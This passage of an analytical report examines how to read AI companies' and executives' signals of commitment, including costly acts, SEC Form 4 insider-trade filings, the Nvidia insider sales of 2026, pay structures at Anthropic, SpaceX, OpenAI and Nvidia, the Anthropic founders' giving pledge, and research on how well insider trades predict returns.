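| Tied hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing checks on AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

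CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if they back down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender pays whether or not they back down.

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that making the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. For reducible costs, the average rating rose with the cost, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. For the other three types, a threat with a cost of 2 was rated no more likely to be carried out than one with a cost of 0. With sunk costs, for instance, the average ratings were 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10.

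This is evidence about what people find convincing, which may not match what is true. Politicians seem to react similarly, at least to the two older types, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both changed how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve.

The CSET report became famous for its passages on companies. It discussed the system card, a document on a model's tests and risks, that OpenAI published with GPT-4. It also praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. According to the report, this showed a willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had seemed to encourage. Holding back a product costs revenue, but a company with an unfinished product or too few chips to serve customers would also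 have waited. The delay is therefore strong evidence of caution only if Claude was ready to sell.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman reprimanded her and said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to an email seen by The New York Times and described by Futurism. His complaint was that the FTC could also read what Toner had written for policymakers.

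The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within five days. In 2024 Toner said that matters had come to a head after the paper (Fortune, 2024). She also said that the four directors who fired him had concluded, after years of such episodes, that they could not believe what he told them. By her account, they dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, and the paper was a trigger.

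OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all publish system cards, so publishing one no longer sets a company apart, though the contents may still differ. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reports in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, but that Anthropic discloses more on some points than OpenAI and Google do.

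Withholding a model is more unusual. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company had decided not to release it to the public and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also publicized how powerful its technology was.

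### Signals that are hard to fake

A related approach is to look for acts that a pretender could hardly perform. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, gives two examples from biology. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which shows they would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't leap that way. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colors, but harmless frogs copy them. Rosenstock argues that calling a signal hard to fake and calling it costly are two ways of describing the same thing, since leaping also uses energy.

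By this standard, a company's published ethical principles are much closer to the frogs' colors. The employees who write them may be entirely sincere, but the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because that depends on other people and pressures.

Rosenstock also warns that a signal becomes less reliable once people reward it. When British colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people began breeding cobras. If reporters and recruits admire executives who make charitable pledges, executives who care little about charity will make them too.

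Rosenstock therefore suggests paying attention to the signals organizations give off in their ordinary work, as well as to their formal commitments. Examples might be how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers, or whom it promotes. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* similarly notes that companies can send signals without intending to, and may see the costs differently than governments do.

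### Four tests for any act

Executives who commit their company's money are spending mostly other people's. A founder who owns 1% of a company bears only $1 million of a $100 million expense, plus any effect on the founder's reputation. Spending personal money is better evidence of belief, but how strong that evidence is depends on the person's wealth. Buying $5 million of shares is a serious bet for someone with $10 million and a trivial one for a billionaire.

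An action is more believable if the person can't reverse it. Money spent on a safety test is gone, while a company can rewrite a policy and a founder can withdraw a pledge that has no legal force. A reversible action still carries some weight if reversing it would be expensive or embarrassing, and what happened to others who backed out can help show whether it would be.

The most important question about an action is whether someone who didn't believe the claim would have done the same. The likelihood ratio measures this. If 90% of worried executives would take some step and 80% of unworried ones would too, seeing an executive take it barely changes the odds that they are worried, however much it costs.

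An action has to be visible for observers to learn from it. Nobody can credit a company for holding back a product they don't know exists. But visibility also attracts imitators, because a public sacrifice can earn a good reputation. Actions that come to light against a person's wishes don't have this problem. Altman, for example, probably didn't write his email about Toner's paper for newspaper readers, so it is better evidence of how he regarded her criticism than a public statement would have been.

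## What insider trading reports show and leave out

Outsiders can apply these tests to an executive's share sale only if they know that it happened, how large it was and whether the seller chose the date. For US public companies, most of that information comes from Form 4, which is free on the SEC's website, usually within days of the trade.

### Reading a Form 4

The two-business-day deadline starts when the trade executes, not when it settles, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so an officer who sells on a Monday has until 10 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday to report it. New insiders list their existing holdings on Form 3, normally within 10 days. Form 5 is for exempt or missed transactions and is due 45 days after the company's financial year ends.

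The SEC's Form 4, *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, has one table for ordinary shares and another for derivatives such as options. Each row gives the date, number of shares, price, number of shares the insider owns afterward and a one-letter code for the type of transaction. There are 20 codes, but a few cover most executive transactions.

| Code | Transaction | What the insider decided |
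|---|---|---|
| P | Purchase, on the market or privately | To put more money in |
| S | Sale, on the market or privately | Usually to take money out |
| M | Exercise of an option or similar right, usually from stock pay | To turn the right into shares, often just before selling them |
| F | Shares withheld to pay tax or an option's exercise price | Often nothing |
| G | Gift | To give shares away for no payment |
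| J | Anything the other codes don't fit | Depends on the footnote |

The transaction code matters because news stories often add the rows together. Arkolith's *Form 4 Transaction Codes Explained* points out that a feed that ignores the codes counts tax withholding as a decision to trade. A September 2026 filing by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shows that the company withheld 45,728 of his shares, worth about $9.7 million at the filing's price of $212.17. A tally that ignored the codes would report this as a sale. Even code S, which marks a sale, can mislead, because some companies cover the tax by selling part of an employee's new shares on the market, and only a footnote explains this.

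Each row also marks the shares as direct holdings, which are in the insider's own name, or indirect holdings, which belong to a trust, a spouse or a company but could still profit the insider. Wealthy insiders often spread their stock across several trusts, so a reader who looks at only one row can badly misjudge how much they have left after a sale. Footnotes explain many of the movements between these holdings. In December 2025, Nvidia director Mark Stevens disclosed in a footnote that one family trust had passed 1,052,800 shares to another to satisfy annuity payments, a transfer that involved no purchase or sale by anyone outside the family.

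Intentionally misstating facts on Form 4 is a federal crime, so the form is much better evidence of what an executive did than an interview is. It does not require executives to give their reasons for a trade.

### Trading plans since the 2022 reform

Senior executives nearly always know something important that the public doesn't. A 10b5-1 plan protects them only if they set the terms of a trade before they learned it. The original SEC rule was easy to abuse because an executive could sign a plan and sell the next day, or sign several and cancel the ones that turned out to be unprofitable.

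The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it. The wait extends to two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, if that is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as adopting a new plan and restarts the wait. Directors and officers must also certify when adopting a plan that they hold no important private information.

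Insiders generally can't run overlapping plans for trades on the open market, and they can rely on a plan for a single trade only once in 12 months. Neither limit applies to sales that only cover the tax on newly delivered stock.

The reform also sped up the reporting of gifts. Insiders used to report them on Form 5, sometimes more than a year later. A donor who gives shares to charity gets a larger tax deduction if the price is high on the date of the gift, so the delay made it possible to backdate a gift to a day when the price was high. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* explains that insiders now report gifts on Form 4, which has a two-day deadline.

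Since 2023, Form 4 has also had a box to mark trades under a 10b5-1 plan. The March 2026 version keeps the box and requires the insider to give the plan's adoption date. Because a single box covers the whole form, a marked form with several sales may include some made outside the plan, and the footnotes may show which ones. NASPP, an association for people who run companies' stock plans, suggested that insiders with planned and unplanned trades on the same day might report them on separate forms.

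The form does not give the terms of the insider's trading plan. A plan to sell 30,000 shares every other month and a plan to sell only above $200 suggest different expectations about the share price. Companies must disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended a plan, how long it runs and how many shares it covers, but not the prices. An insider who learns good news can still cancel a planned sale, since cancelling is not a trade. The public learns of the cancellation only in the next quarterly report. Too many cancellations would weaken the claim that the insider adopted the plan in good faith.

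### Mark Stevens's $946 million

Nvidia's filings in autumn 2026 attracted attention because of what happened in November. The board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on November 11 after reports of extramarital affairs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026). One reported affair was with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of rerouting Nvidia chips to China. *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026) reported that US intelligence officials believe she works for China's intelligence services. Jensen Huang disputes that, and said in prepared Senate testimony that he never gave her confidential information. The board reinstated him on November 23.

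Nvidia director Stevens sold about 4.2 million shares between August 31 and September 18. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia board director cashed out $1 billion in stock* reported that he sold without a trading plan, and asked in its subheading whether he knew something that others didn't. The sales in the three filings total $946.5 million. The same shares would have been worth about $643 million on December 2.

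Paydirt's *Mark A Stevens sold $300.1M of NVIDIA (NVDA)* includes his trading record, so the sale can be compared with his earlier behavior. Stevens filed eight sales and no purchases in twelve months, totaling about $1.5 billion.

| Earliest trade in the filing | Shares | Value ($ million) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | 350,000 | 63.6 | $182 |
| December 19, 2025 | 222,500 | 40.1 | $180 |
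| March 20, 2026 | 221,682 | 38.5 | $174 |
| June 2, 2026 | 1,000,000 | 221.1 | $221 |
| June 18, 2026 | 885,000 | 186.0 | $210 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,848,501 | 410.8 | $222 |
| September 3, 2026 | 1,022,239 | 235.6 | $230 |
| September 18, 2026 | 1,366,000 | 300.1 | $220 |

He sold more in those three weeks than in the previous nine months combined, which would be somewhat more likely if he had heard bad news. But his sales jumped in size in June, when the price passed $200. He never sold more than 350,000 shares in a filing at prices below $185, and never fewer than 885,000 at prices above $210. This pattern fits someone who thinks the stock is getting expensive, or who sells when the price rises.

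The gap between June 18 and August 31 also has an ordinary explanation. Companies usually bar directors from trading in the weeks before quarterly results, and Nvidia issued its forecast in late August.

Nvidia's later share price doesn't help much either. All eight sales, including those from December 2025, were made above the $151.72 close on December 2, 2026, but the same is true of sales at almost any time that year. Showing that Stevens traded on the scandal would require evidence of when he learned about it, such as board minutes or emails, which a Form 4 doesn't contain. Directors may legally trade without a plan, so the lack of one isn't evidence against him. It means only that he chose the dates himself and lacks the defense a plan would have given him.

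### The general counsel's planned sale

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sold 30,000 shares from a family trust on November 19, the day before the 14% fall, at an average of about $151, but under a plan he had adopted 181 days earlier, on May 22. An earlier sale under the plan, of 30,460 shares at about $223 each on September 21, came 122 days after adoption, which is also longer than the longest wait the rule can require.

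Two sales of nearly the same size, about two months apart and at very different prices, suggest a plan to sell on set dates. Ehsan concluded that the November sale gives no basis for claiming that Teter knew something. The sale was about 1% of his holdings and did not save him much. The stock jumped 31% when Huang returned, and by November 24 the shares Teter had sold were worth 2.6% more than he got for them.

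The main question is therefore what Teter knew on May 22, when the rule required him to have no important private information. The Form 4 doesn't show this, but the long delay makes it hard to explain the sale as a reaction to events in November.

Ehsan also noted that no Nvidia insider had chosen to buy shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in*, reported that the company's investigation continued after the resignation. Insiders who knew how it was going probably could not legally buy, however cheap they thought the stock was, so the lack of purchases after such a steep fall may not show a lack of confidence.

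### Jensen Huang's trusts and the missing shares

Some months before he resigned, Huang and his wife, Lori, gave nearly 59 million shares, worth over $10.5 billion, to a family trust, according to International Business Times UK's *Jensen Huang Moved $10.5B in NVIDIA Stock Into a Family Trust* (2026). The gift raised no cash and completed an estate plan about ten years old that used grantor retained annuity trusts. The owner puts shares into such a trust, which pays back a fixed amount over a set period, and any growth beyond that passes to the heirs largely free of gift tax. Someone who sets one up expects, or at least hopes, that the shares will rise. But the Huangs set theirs up about a decade ago, so the transfer is almost no evidence of what Jensen Huang thought of Nvidia's price in 2026.

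The other change in his holdings is much smaller and still has no public explanation. On September 18, Huang reported 70,100,666 shares in his own name. On December 2, after his return, he filed a new Form 3 that listed 69,754,918. The difference is 345,748 shares, which Gerut (2026) valued at about $52.5 million in *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock*. The 45,728 shares withheld for tax in September don't account for it, and he filed no ownership reports in between. His holdings through three trusts and six companies did not change. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Gerut's request for comment.

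A gap in the rules may explain the lack of filings. Huang was not an insider for most of the time between the resignation and the reinstatement. People who leave a company must report later trades only in limited circumstances, mainly when a trade reverses one they made shortly before leaving. Huang could therefore have disposed of shares during that time without filing a Form 4.

An ordinary market sale still seems unlikely, because a former chief executive must normally file another notice, Form 144, to sell stock in the first three months after leaving, and Huang's latest one dates from October 2025. He might have given the shares away. They might also have been stock pay that he lost by resigning, since companies can include undelivered restricted stock units in the holdings on Form 4 and employees who resign usually forfeit them. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. The shares amount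 to about 0.04% of the 811 million he reported in December, so even a sale would be weak evidence that he had lost faith in the company.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

The SEC has opened a civil investigation of Nvidia. Almazora, citing The Wall Street Journal, says it is partly about whether the company's disclosures misled investors, especially about its business in Asia. That part concerns the company's statements, not Stevens's or Teter's trades.

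An investor's lawsuit in federal court in California accuses Nvidia directors and executives of earning $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags about Huang's relationship, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. Another shareholder, Steve Schnipper, sued on November 18 over company filings that he calls false or misleading. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. Newsweek reported in December 2026 that a Justice Department official had said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

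### Trades that never reach a Form 4

Private companies are the largest gap. Insiders start filing only when their company becomes subject to the SEC's reporting rules, which for most AI companies happens when they list their shares. The leader of a private company can therefore praise its prospects in public and sell shares the same week without having to disclose the sale at the time. Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, for example, its founders and employees could have sold stock to private investors without filing a Form 4. A few such sales become public later, because a company's S-1 must describe some large transactions with its directors and officers over the previous three years.

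Even after a company goes public, most of its staff don't have to report their trades. The thousands of Anthropic employees who hold stock are not insiders under the reporting rules, and neither is a prominent researcher who owns $100 million of it, unless the company counts that person as an officer. The same is true of someone who runs an AI laboratory inside a larger company without holding one of its most senior posts.

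Insiders can also raise cash by borrowing against their shares. These loans don't appear on Form 4, although companies disclose to shareholders each year how many shares their directors and top executives have pledged. Such a loan is poor evidence of pessimism, because the borrower still loses money if the price falls. A hedge is better evidence, because it pays out when the shares drop. Insiders must report puts, calls and swaps on their own company's stock on Form 4, but not bets against a broad stock index or a rival's shares. A chip executive who privately expected the AI market to crash could use those bets to prepare for it.

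Moving shares into a trust can remove them from insider trading reports entirely. Huang reported about 811 million shares in December, while Bilanz's *Wie Jensen und Lori Huang ihr Vermögen verwalten und schützen* (2026) puts the couple's holdings at 870 million. The difference almost exactly matches their gift to the family trust. If that trust sells shares, the sale may never appear on a Form 4, depending on who controls the trust and who benefits from it.

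A large total for "insider selling" can therefore be both too small, because it omits these trades, and too big, because it includes transactions that nobody chose for their timing. Huang's gift, the shares withheld for his tax, Teter's two planned sales and Stevens's three sales from August and September add up to about $11.5 billion, and the gift makes up more than 90% of that. Only Stevens's $946 million, about 8% of the total, came from sales whose dates an insider picked without a plan.

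## How AI leaders are paid, and why most of them sell shares

Most senior people at AI companies receive far more in shares than in cash. They have to sell some shares to buy a house or hold other investments, so even those who think highly of the company are likely to sell steadily. How much executives gain from talking up the company depends on the form of their pay.

### What each kind of pay rewards

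In an invented example, a company's shares trade at $100. Its chief executive can choose a cautious plan that will raise the price to $110 or a gamble that is equally likely to move it to $180 or $20. The gamble would leave the shares at $100 on average, so shareholders should prefer the cautious plan. The table shows what the executive would receive, in millions of dollars, under four kinds of pay.

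| Pay | Cautious plan ($110) | Gamble succeeds ($180) | Gamble fails ($20) | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of $1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 RSUs | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Options to buy 40,000 shares at $100 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Award of 10,000 shares if the price reaches $150 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

A salaried executive has no financial reason to prefer either plan, and one with RSUs wants what the shareholders want. An executive with options gets four times as much on average from the gamble, because options pay for every dollar the share price is above $100 and pay zero however far it falls below. The milestone award pays nothing under the cautious plan, so its holder has a financial reason to gamble.

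Options stop rewarding risk when their purchase price is far below the market price. If the executive could buy the 40,000 shares at $10, the cautious plan would pay $4 million and the gamble an average of $3.6 million. An early employee's old options therefore work much like shares, while newly granted ones reward risk.

How much an executive gains from a speech also depends on the form of pay. A speech that lifts the share price from $110 to $115 makes RSUs about 5% more valuable and the $100 options 50% more valuable. The holder of the milestone award gains nothing from that rise, but would earn $1.5 million if the same speech lifted the price from $145 to $150. Holders of shares and options gain only if the effect lasts until they can sell, so praise for a company deserves more suspicion shortly before its executives can sell.

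A founder's stake works like RSUs with no conditions attached, but it is often so large that the founder's other pay hardly matters. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million Anthropic shares after the IPO, counting options and RSUs close to delivery. A lasting 1% rise from $83 a share would add about $197 million to their value, or 140 times his annual salary. This stake is the main source of his bias when he talks about Anthropic's prospects.

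Under none of these kinds of pay is an executive charged for harm to people outside the company. Suppose the failed gamble also does $50 billion of damage to strangers. The figures in the table stay the same unless a court makes the company pay. If that bankrupts the company, the share price falls from $20 to zero. The executive with RSUs then loses another $200,000, and the one with options loses nothing more. Damage of $5 trillion would cost them no more than that, because a share price can't go below zero.

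A board could write a contract that lets it take back past pay after an accident, but it could recover only what it had paid. The people who might be harmed also have no part in negotiating the contract. Courts can sometimes reach an executive's personal wealth through criminal cases and lawsuits.

Anthropic told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. That duty applies to how the board runs the company and doesn't change what an RSU pays.

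### Why an optimist sells

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth investors should put in a risky asset if the alternative is a safe one, such as US Treasury bills. In the simplest case the answer is

best share of wealth = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more the asset earns in a year than the safe one. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average. Risk aversion measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would give up about 1.5% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%.

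Suppose an executive with that risk aversion expects the company's stock to earn 10 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, with a volatility of 50%. If the broad market earns about 5 points more than bills, the executive expects the stock to beat the market by about 5 points a year. The best share of wealth to hold in the stock is 0.10 ÷ (3 × 0.25), or about 13%.

The answer is low because the expected gain grows in proportion to the amount held, while the penalty for risk grows with the square of that amount. If the share of wealth in the stock is w, the holding is worth 0.10w − 0.375w² of this executive's wealth a year. That is a gain of about 0.7% of wealth at a 13% share and a loss of about 24% at a 95% share, so an executive with 95% in the stock would be better off keeping everything in Treasury bills.

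An executive with $10 million, of which $9.5 million is company stock, should therefore sell about $8.2 million of it. A colleague with the same holdings who expects the stock to do no better than Treasury bills should sell all of it. The more optimistic executive still sells 86% of the stock, and if both sell gradually, their filings could look the same for years.

The share that someone chooses to keep is more informative. With a volatility of 50%, the formula gives these answers:

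| Expected excess return | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 3 | Risk aversion of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 30% | 120% | 40% | 24% |

Only someone who is both very optimistic and unusually tolerant of risk would keep everything. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would keep 95% only if they expected the stock to beat Treasury bills by 71 percentage points a year. An answer of 120% means borrowing to buy more.

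These figures are probably too high for most employees, because the formula leaves out other investments and future pay. If the first executive could also buy a broad fund with a 5% excess return and 16% volatility, and the company's stock tended to move one for one with the market, the best share would fall from 13% to about 7%. The executive's salary and undelivered RSUs also depend on the company, which is another reason to sell.

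Taxes discourage selling, since a sale triggers tax on the gain. The formula also assumes that losing half of $20 billion hurts as much as losing half of $200,000, which seems doubtful. Founders may also want to keep their voting power. Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.4% of their holdings in the IPO. Any of these reasons could help explain that, as could confidence in the company.

The formula fits Anthropic's employees better. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. An engineer who held the reported average of $44 million in stock could easily have 95% of their wealth in Anthropic, even after years of saving on that salary.

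Many employees did not have to wait for the full lock-up to end. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 allowed employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders to sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading. These sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings and subject to other conditions. More shares could become eligible for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, on December 15, 2026, and January 5, January 19 and February 2, 2027.

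Heavy selling around those dates would be weak evidence that employees had lost faith in the company, because under the formula even optimists should sell. The selling could still push the share price down. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that the end of insiders' lock-ups could contribute to a wider market correction.

### Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Nvidia

Anthropic's seven founders own almost equal amounts of stock. Before the IPO, their holdings ranged from about 232 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Each figure includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs.

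*Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes how the company keeps its founders' pay equal. Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, and $1.4 million a year from July 2026. In 2026 each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million RSUs. The RSUs alone come to about $244 million at the IPO price, and Anthropic delivers them quarterly over several years as long as the holder stays.

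The pay tables list only the Amodeis, because Anthropic doesn't count the other five founders as executive officers, but the company says it pays all seven equally. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that this was unusual. Equal pay removes one ordinary reason for a founder to push for faster growth, since a founder who does so earns no more than one who argues for caution. But all seven still gain when the share price rises.

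Press estimates of Dario Amodei's total pay for 2025 differ. Gerut's figures imply about $14 million, while Stanciuc (2026) reported $18 million in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, citing a prospectus seen by Reuters. Even the larger figure is less than 0.1% of the value of his stake, so his pay can hardly affect what he says or does.

The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days and starts to loosen in mid-May 2027. Canelakes adds that the rest of their shares could be released early, after the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results. For most other holders, the 180-day limit could end early, after the first-quarter results. A lock-up is a contract, but the banks managing an offering can usually waive it.

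Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about how owning so much stock affects their staff. Fore, citing Axios, reported in August that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Any candidate can say they would accept that, and some pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. One candidate wrote on the workplace site Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy, which is more believable than the answer the company presumably wanted.

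Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, depends on milestones. Before the company's IPO in June 2026, SpaceX gave him two awards totaling 1.3 billion restricted shares, Gerut reported. Both require SpaceX to reach certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other also requires data centers in space. The two awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion in total.

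Accepting such an award is weak evidence that Musk expects a Mars colony, unless he gave up something for it, because a free award is worth having however unlikely it is to pay out. The awards give him a reason to promote both the colony and data centers in space, and to spend SpaceX's money on them. His forecasts about data centers in space therefore deserve more skepticism than those of an engineer on salary.

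Sam Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. In an interview published on October 5, 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called not taking the stock a mistake that had destroyed trust, and said he wished he had taken it.

Altman holds no OpenAI stock, so he gains less from exaggerating the company's value than a shareholder would, which in theory makes his claims more trustworthy. But listeners can estimate a shareholder's bias from the size of the stake, while they have to guess at Altman's motives. He also has large personal investments elsewhere, including in the fusion company Helion, which could benefit from AI's demand for electricity, so he isn't financially neutral about AI.

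In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission first if it went public. Asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the stock fell, he replied, "Then it falls." That is easy for someone without shares to say. The same answer would mean more from Dario Amodei, because a 20% fall from the IPO price would reduce the value of his holding by about $3.9 billion.

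Jensen Huang's yearly pay is small compared with his stake in Nvidia. For the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia valued his pay at $49.9 million, including a salary of about $1.5 million and about $38.8 million in stock. The stock awards depended on Nvidia's operating profit and on how its shares performed against the S&P 500 index over three years. He reported about 811 million shares in December 2026, so a 1% change in the share price changes the value of his stake by about $1.2 billion, roughly 25 times that year's pay.

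New grants are therefore a poor guide to the motives of founders like Huang and Amodei. Pay packages matter more for executives who joined later, such as Nvidia's general counsel, because their wealth comes mainly from stock their employers gave them.

### The pledge to give away 80%

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their stakes, which suggests that they care about more than money. Whether the promise is good evidence of this depends on the four tests for a costly act: whose money it is, whether the person can undo the act, whether someone without the belief would have done the same, and who can see it.

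The founders would certainly be giving away their own money, but keeping the pledge would not force any of them to live differently. At $83 a share, 80% of the shares that Dario Amodei kept are worth about $15.8 billion. The remaining 20% are worth about $3.9 billion, which is more than his entire fortune when he announced the pledge. Each founder was worth about $3.7 billion in January 2026, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*.

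The founders could also easily take back the pledge, because it is not legally binding and they have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Doing so would be embarrassing, especially in front of the staff, since about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its stock donation program. The company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones.

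Amodei has already donated a small part of his stake. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million shares listed under Amodei's name are held in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants over time. Amodei still votes those shares, but he no longer owns them and can't take them back. They are worth about $380 million at the IPO price, more than the $280 million of stock he sold for himself but only about 2% of what he has pledged. Donor-advised funds also have no deadline for passing money on to working charities.

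The January pledge is some evidence of concern about inequality. Other technology billionaires could win the same goodwill from recruits and regulators, but few have offered 80% of their company stock. In the essay that announced the pledge, Amodei also complained that many wealthy people in the industry had become cynical about philanthropy. The evidence is limited because a founder who cared only about money could have made the same promise and put off the giving forever. If 40% of founders concerned about inequality would make such a pledge and 20% of other founders would, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise an observer's probability that the concern is real from 50% to 67%.

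The founders made the pledge in public, so it could have been partly for show. The donor-advised funds are better evidence, because readers learned about them from ownership details in a registration document. Stronger evidence may come starting in mid-May 2027, when the founders can begin to sell or give away more of their stock. The Amodeis would have to report gifts on Form 4, but the other five founders may not have to, because Anthropic doesn't count them as executive officers.

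Supporters of the pledge can argue that it weakens the profit motive when safety and revenue conflict. If a long safety delay cut Anthropic's share price by 20%, a founder who planned to keep everything would lose about $3.9 billion, while one who planned to keep a fifth would lose about $0.8 billion. With less to lose, the second founder could give more weight to other motives, including fear of an accident.

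One reply is that the founder can drop the pledge just when the money becomes tempting. A second is that the other $3.1 billion still matters to someone who means to spend it on good causes. A founder who believed the money would save hundreds of thousands of lives might be more reluctant to accept the delay than one who wanted it for personal luxuries.

The pledge also leaves the founders with their status and, through their special voting share, their control. Altman's case suggests that such rewards can give even a leader with almost no equity strong personal reasons to build quickly. When his interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

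Founder control could also help safety, since founders with a majority of votes can accept a lower share price without fear that other shareholders will remove them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could say no when commercial and safety aims conflict. Part of Anthropic's answer is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of the board. If that works as planned, it separates decisions from profit more firmly than a revocable pledge.

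Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the S-1 understates how much they would pay for safety. The employees own a great deal of stock, and most have not promised to give away 80% of it, so they could lose heavily from a decision that lowered the share price.

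OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. A revolt by employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, and heavy pressure from investors brought him back.

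## What studies of insider trades have found

If executives paid in shares have good reasons to sell even when they are optimistic, the average insider sale should be weak evidence about a company's future. Economists have tested this against decades of filings and mostly confirmed it. But some kinds of trade predict share prices much better than others, and executives often trade against the tone of their public remarks.

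In most of these studies, researchers take a large set of trades, follow each stock for some months afterward, and subtract what similar stocks earned over that time from its return. They call the difference the abnormal return. If it tends to be positive after insiders buy, or negative after they sell, the insiders probably knew something the market didn't or judged the same facts better.

### Purchases predict returns better than sales

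*Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) examined just over a million trades at companies on the three main US exchanges from 1975 to 1995. It scored each company by its managers' purchases minus their sales over six months, divided by their total trades, and tracked its stock for the next year. Companies with heavy buying beat those with heavy selling by 7.8 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because managers tended to buy small and cheap companies, which did well in those years anyway. Comparing each company with others of similar size and price reduced the gap to 4.8 points.

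Purchases accounted for nearly all the predictive power. When at least three managers traded, almost all of their trades were purchases and the sums were large, the stock earned an extra 4.8 percentage points over the next year, or an extra 7.3 at small companies. When managers sold in the same concentrated way, the stock did no worse than others.

Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (2003), asked how much insiders themselves earned. They took 558,229 open-market trades by officers and directors between 1975 and 1996 and imagined two funds. One bought every share insiders bought, on the same day, and held it for six months. The other did the same with every share insiders sold. They chose six months because US law makes insiders hand back the profit if they buy and sell within a shorter time.

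The purchase fund earned 26.3% a year, the sale fund 15.9% and the market 15.6%. After adjusting for the kinds of stock each fund held, the purchase fund beat its benchmarks by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a month, or more than 6% a year. The sale fund trailed by at most 0.17 points a month, which could easily be chance.

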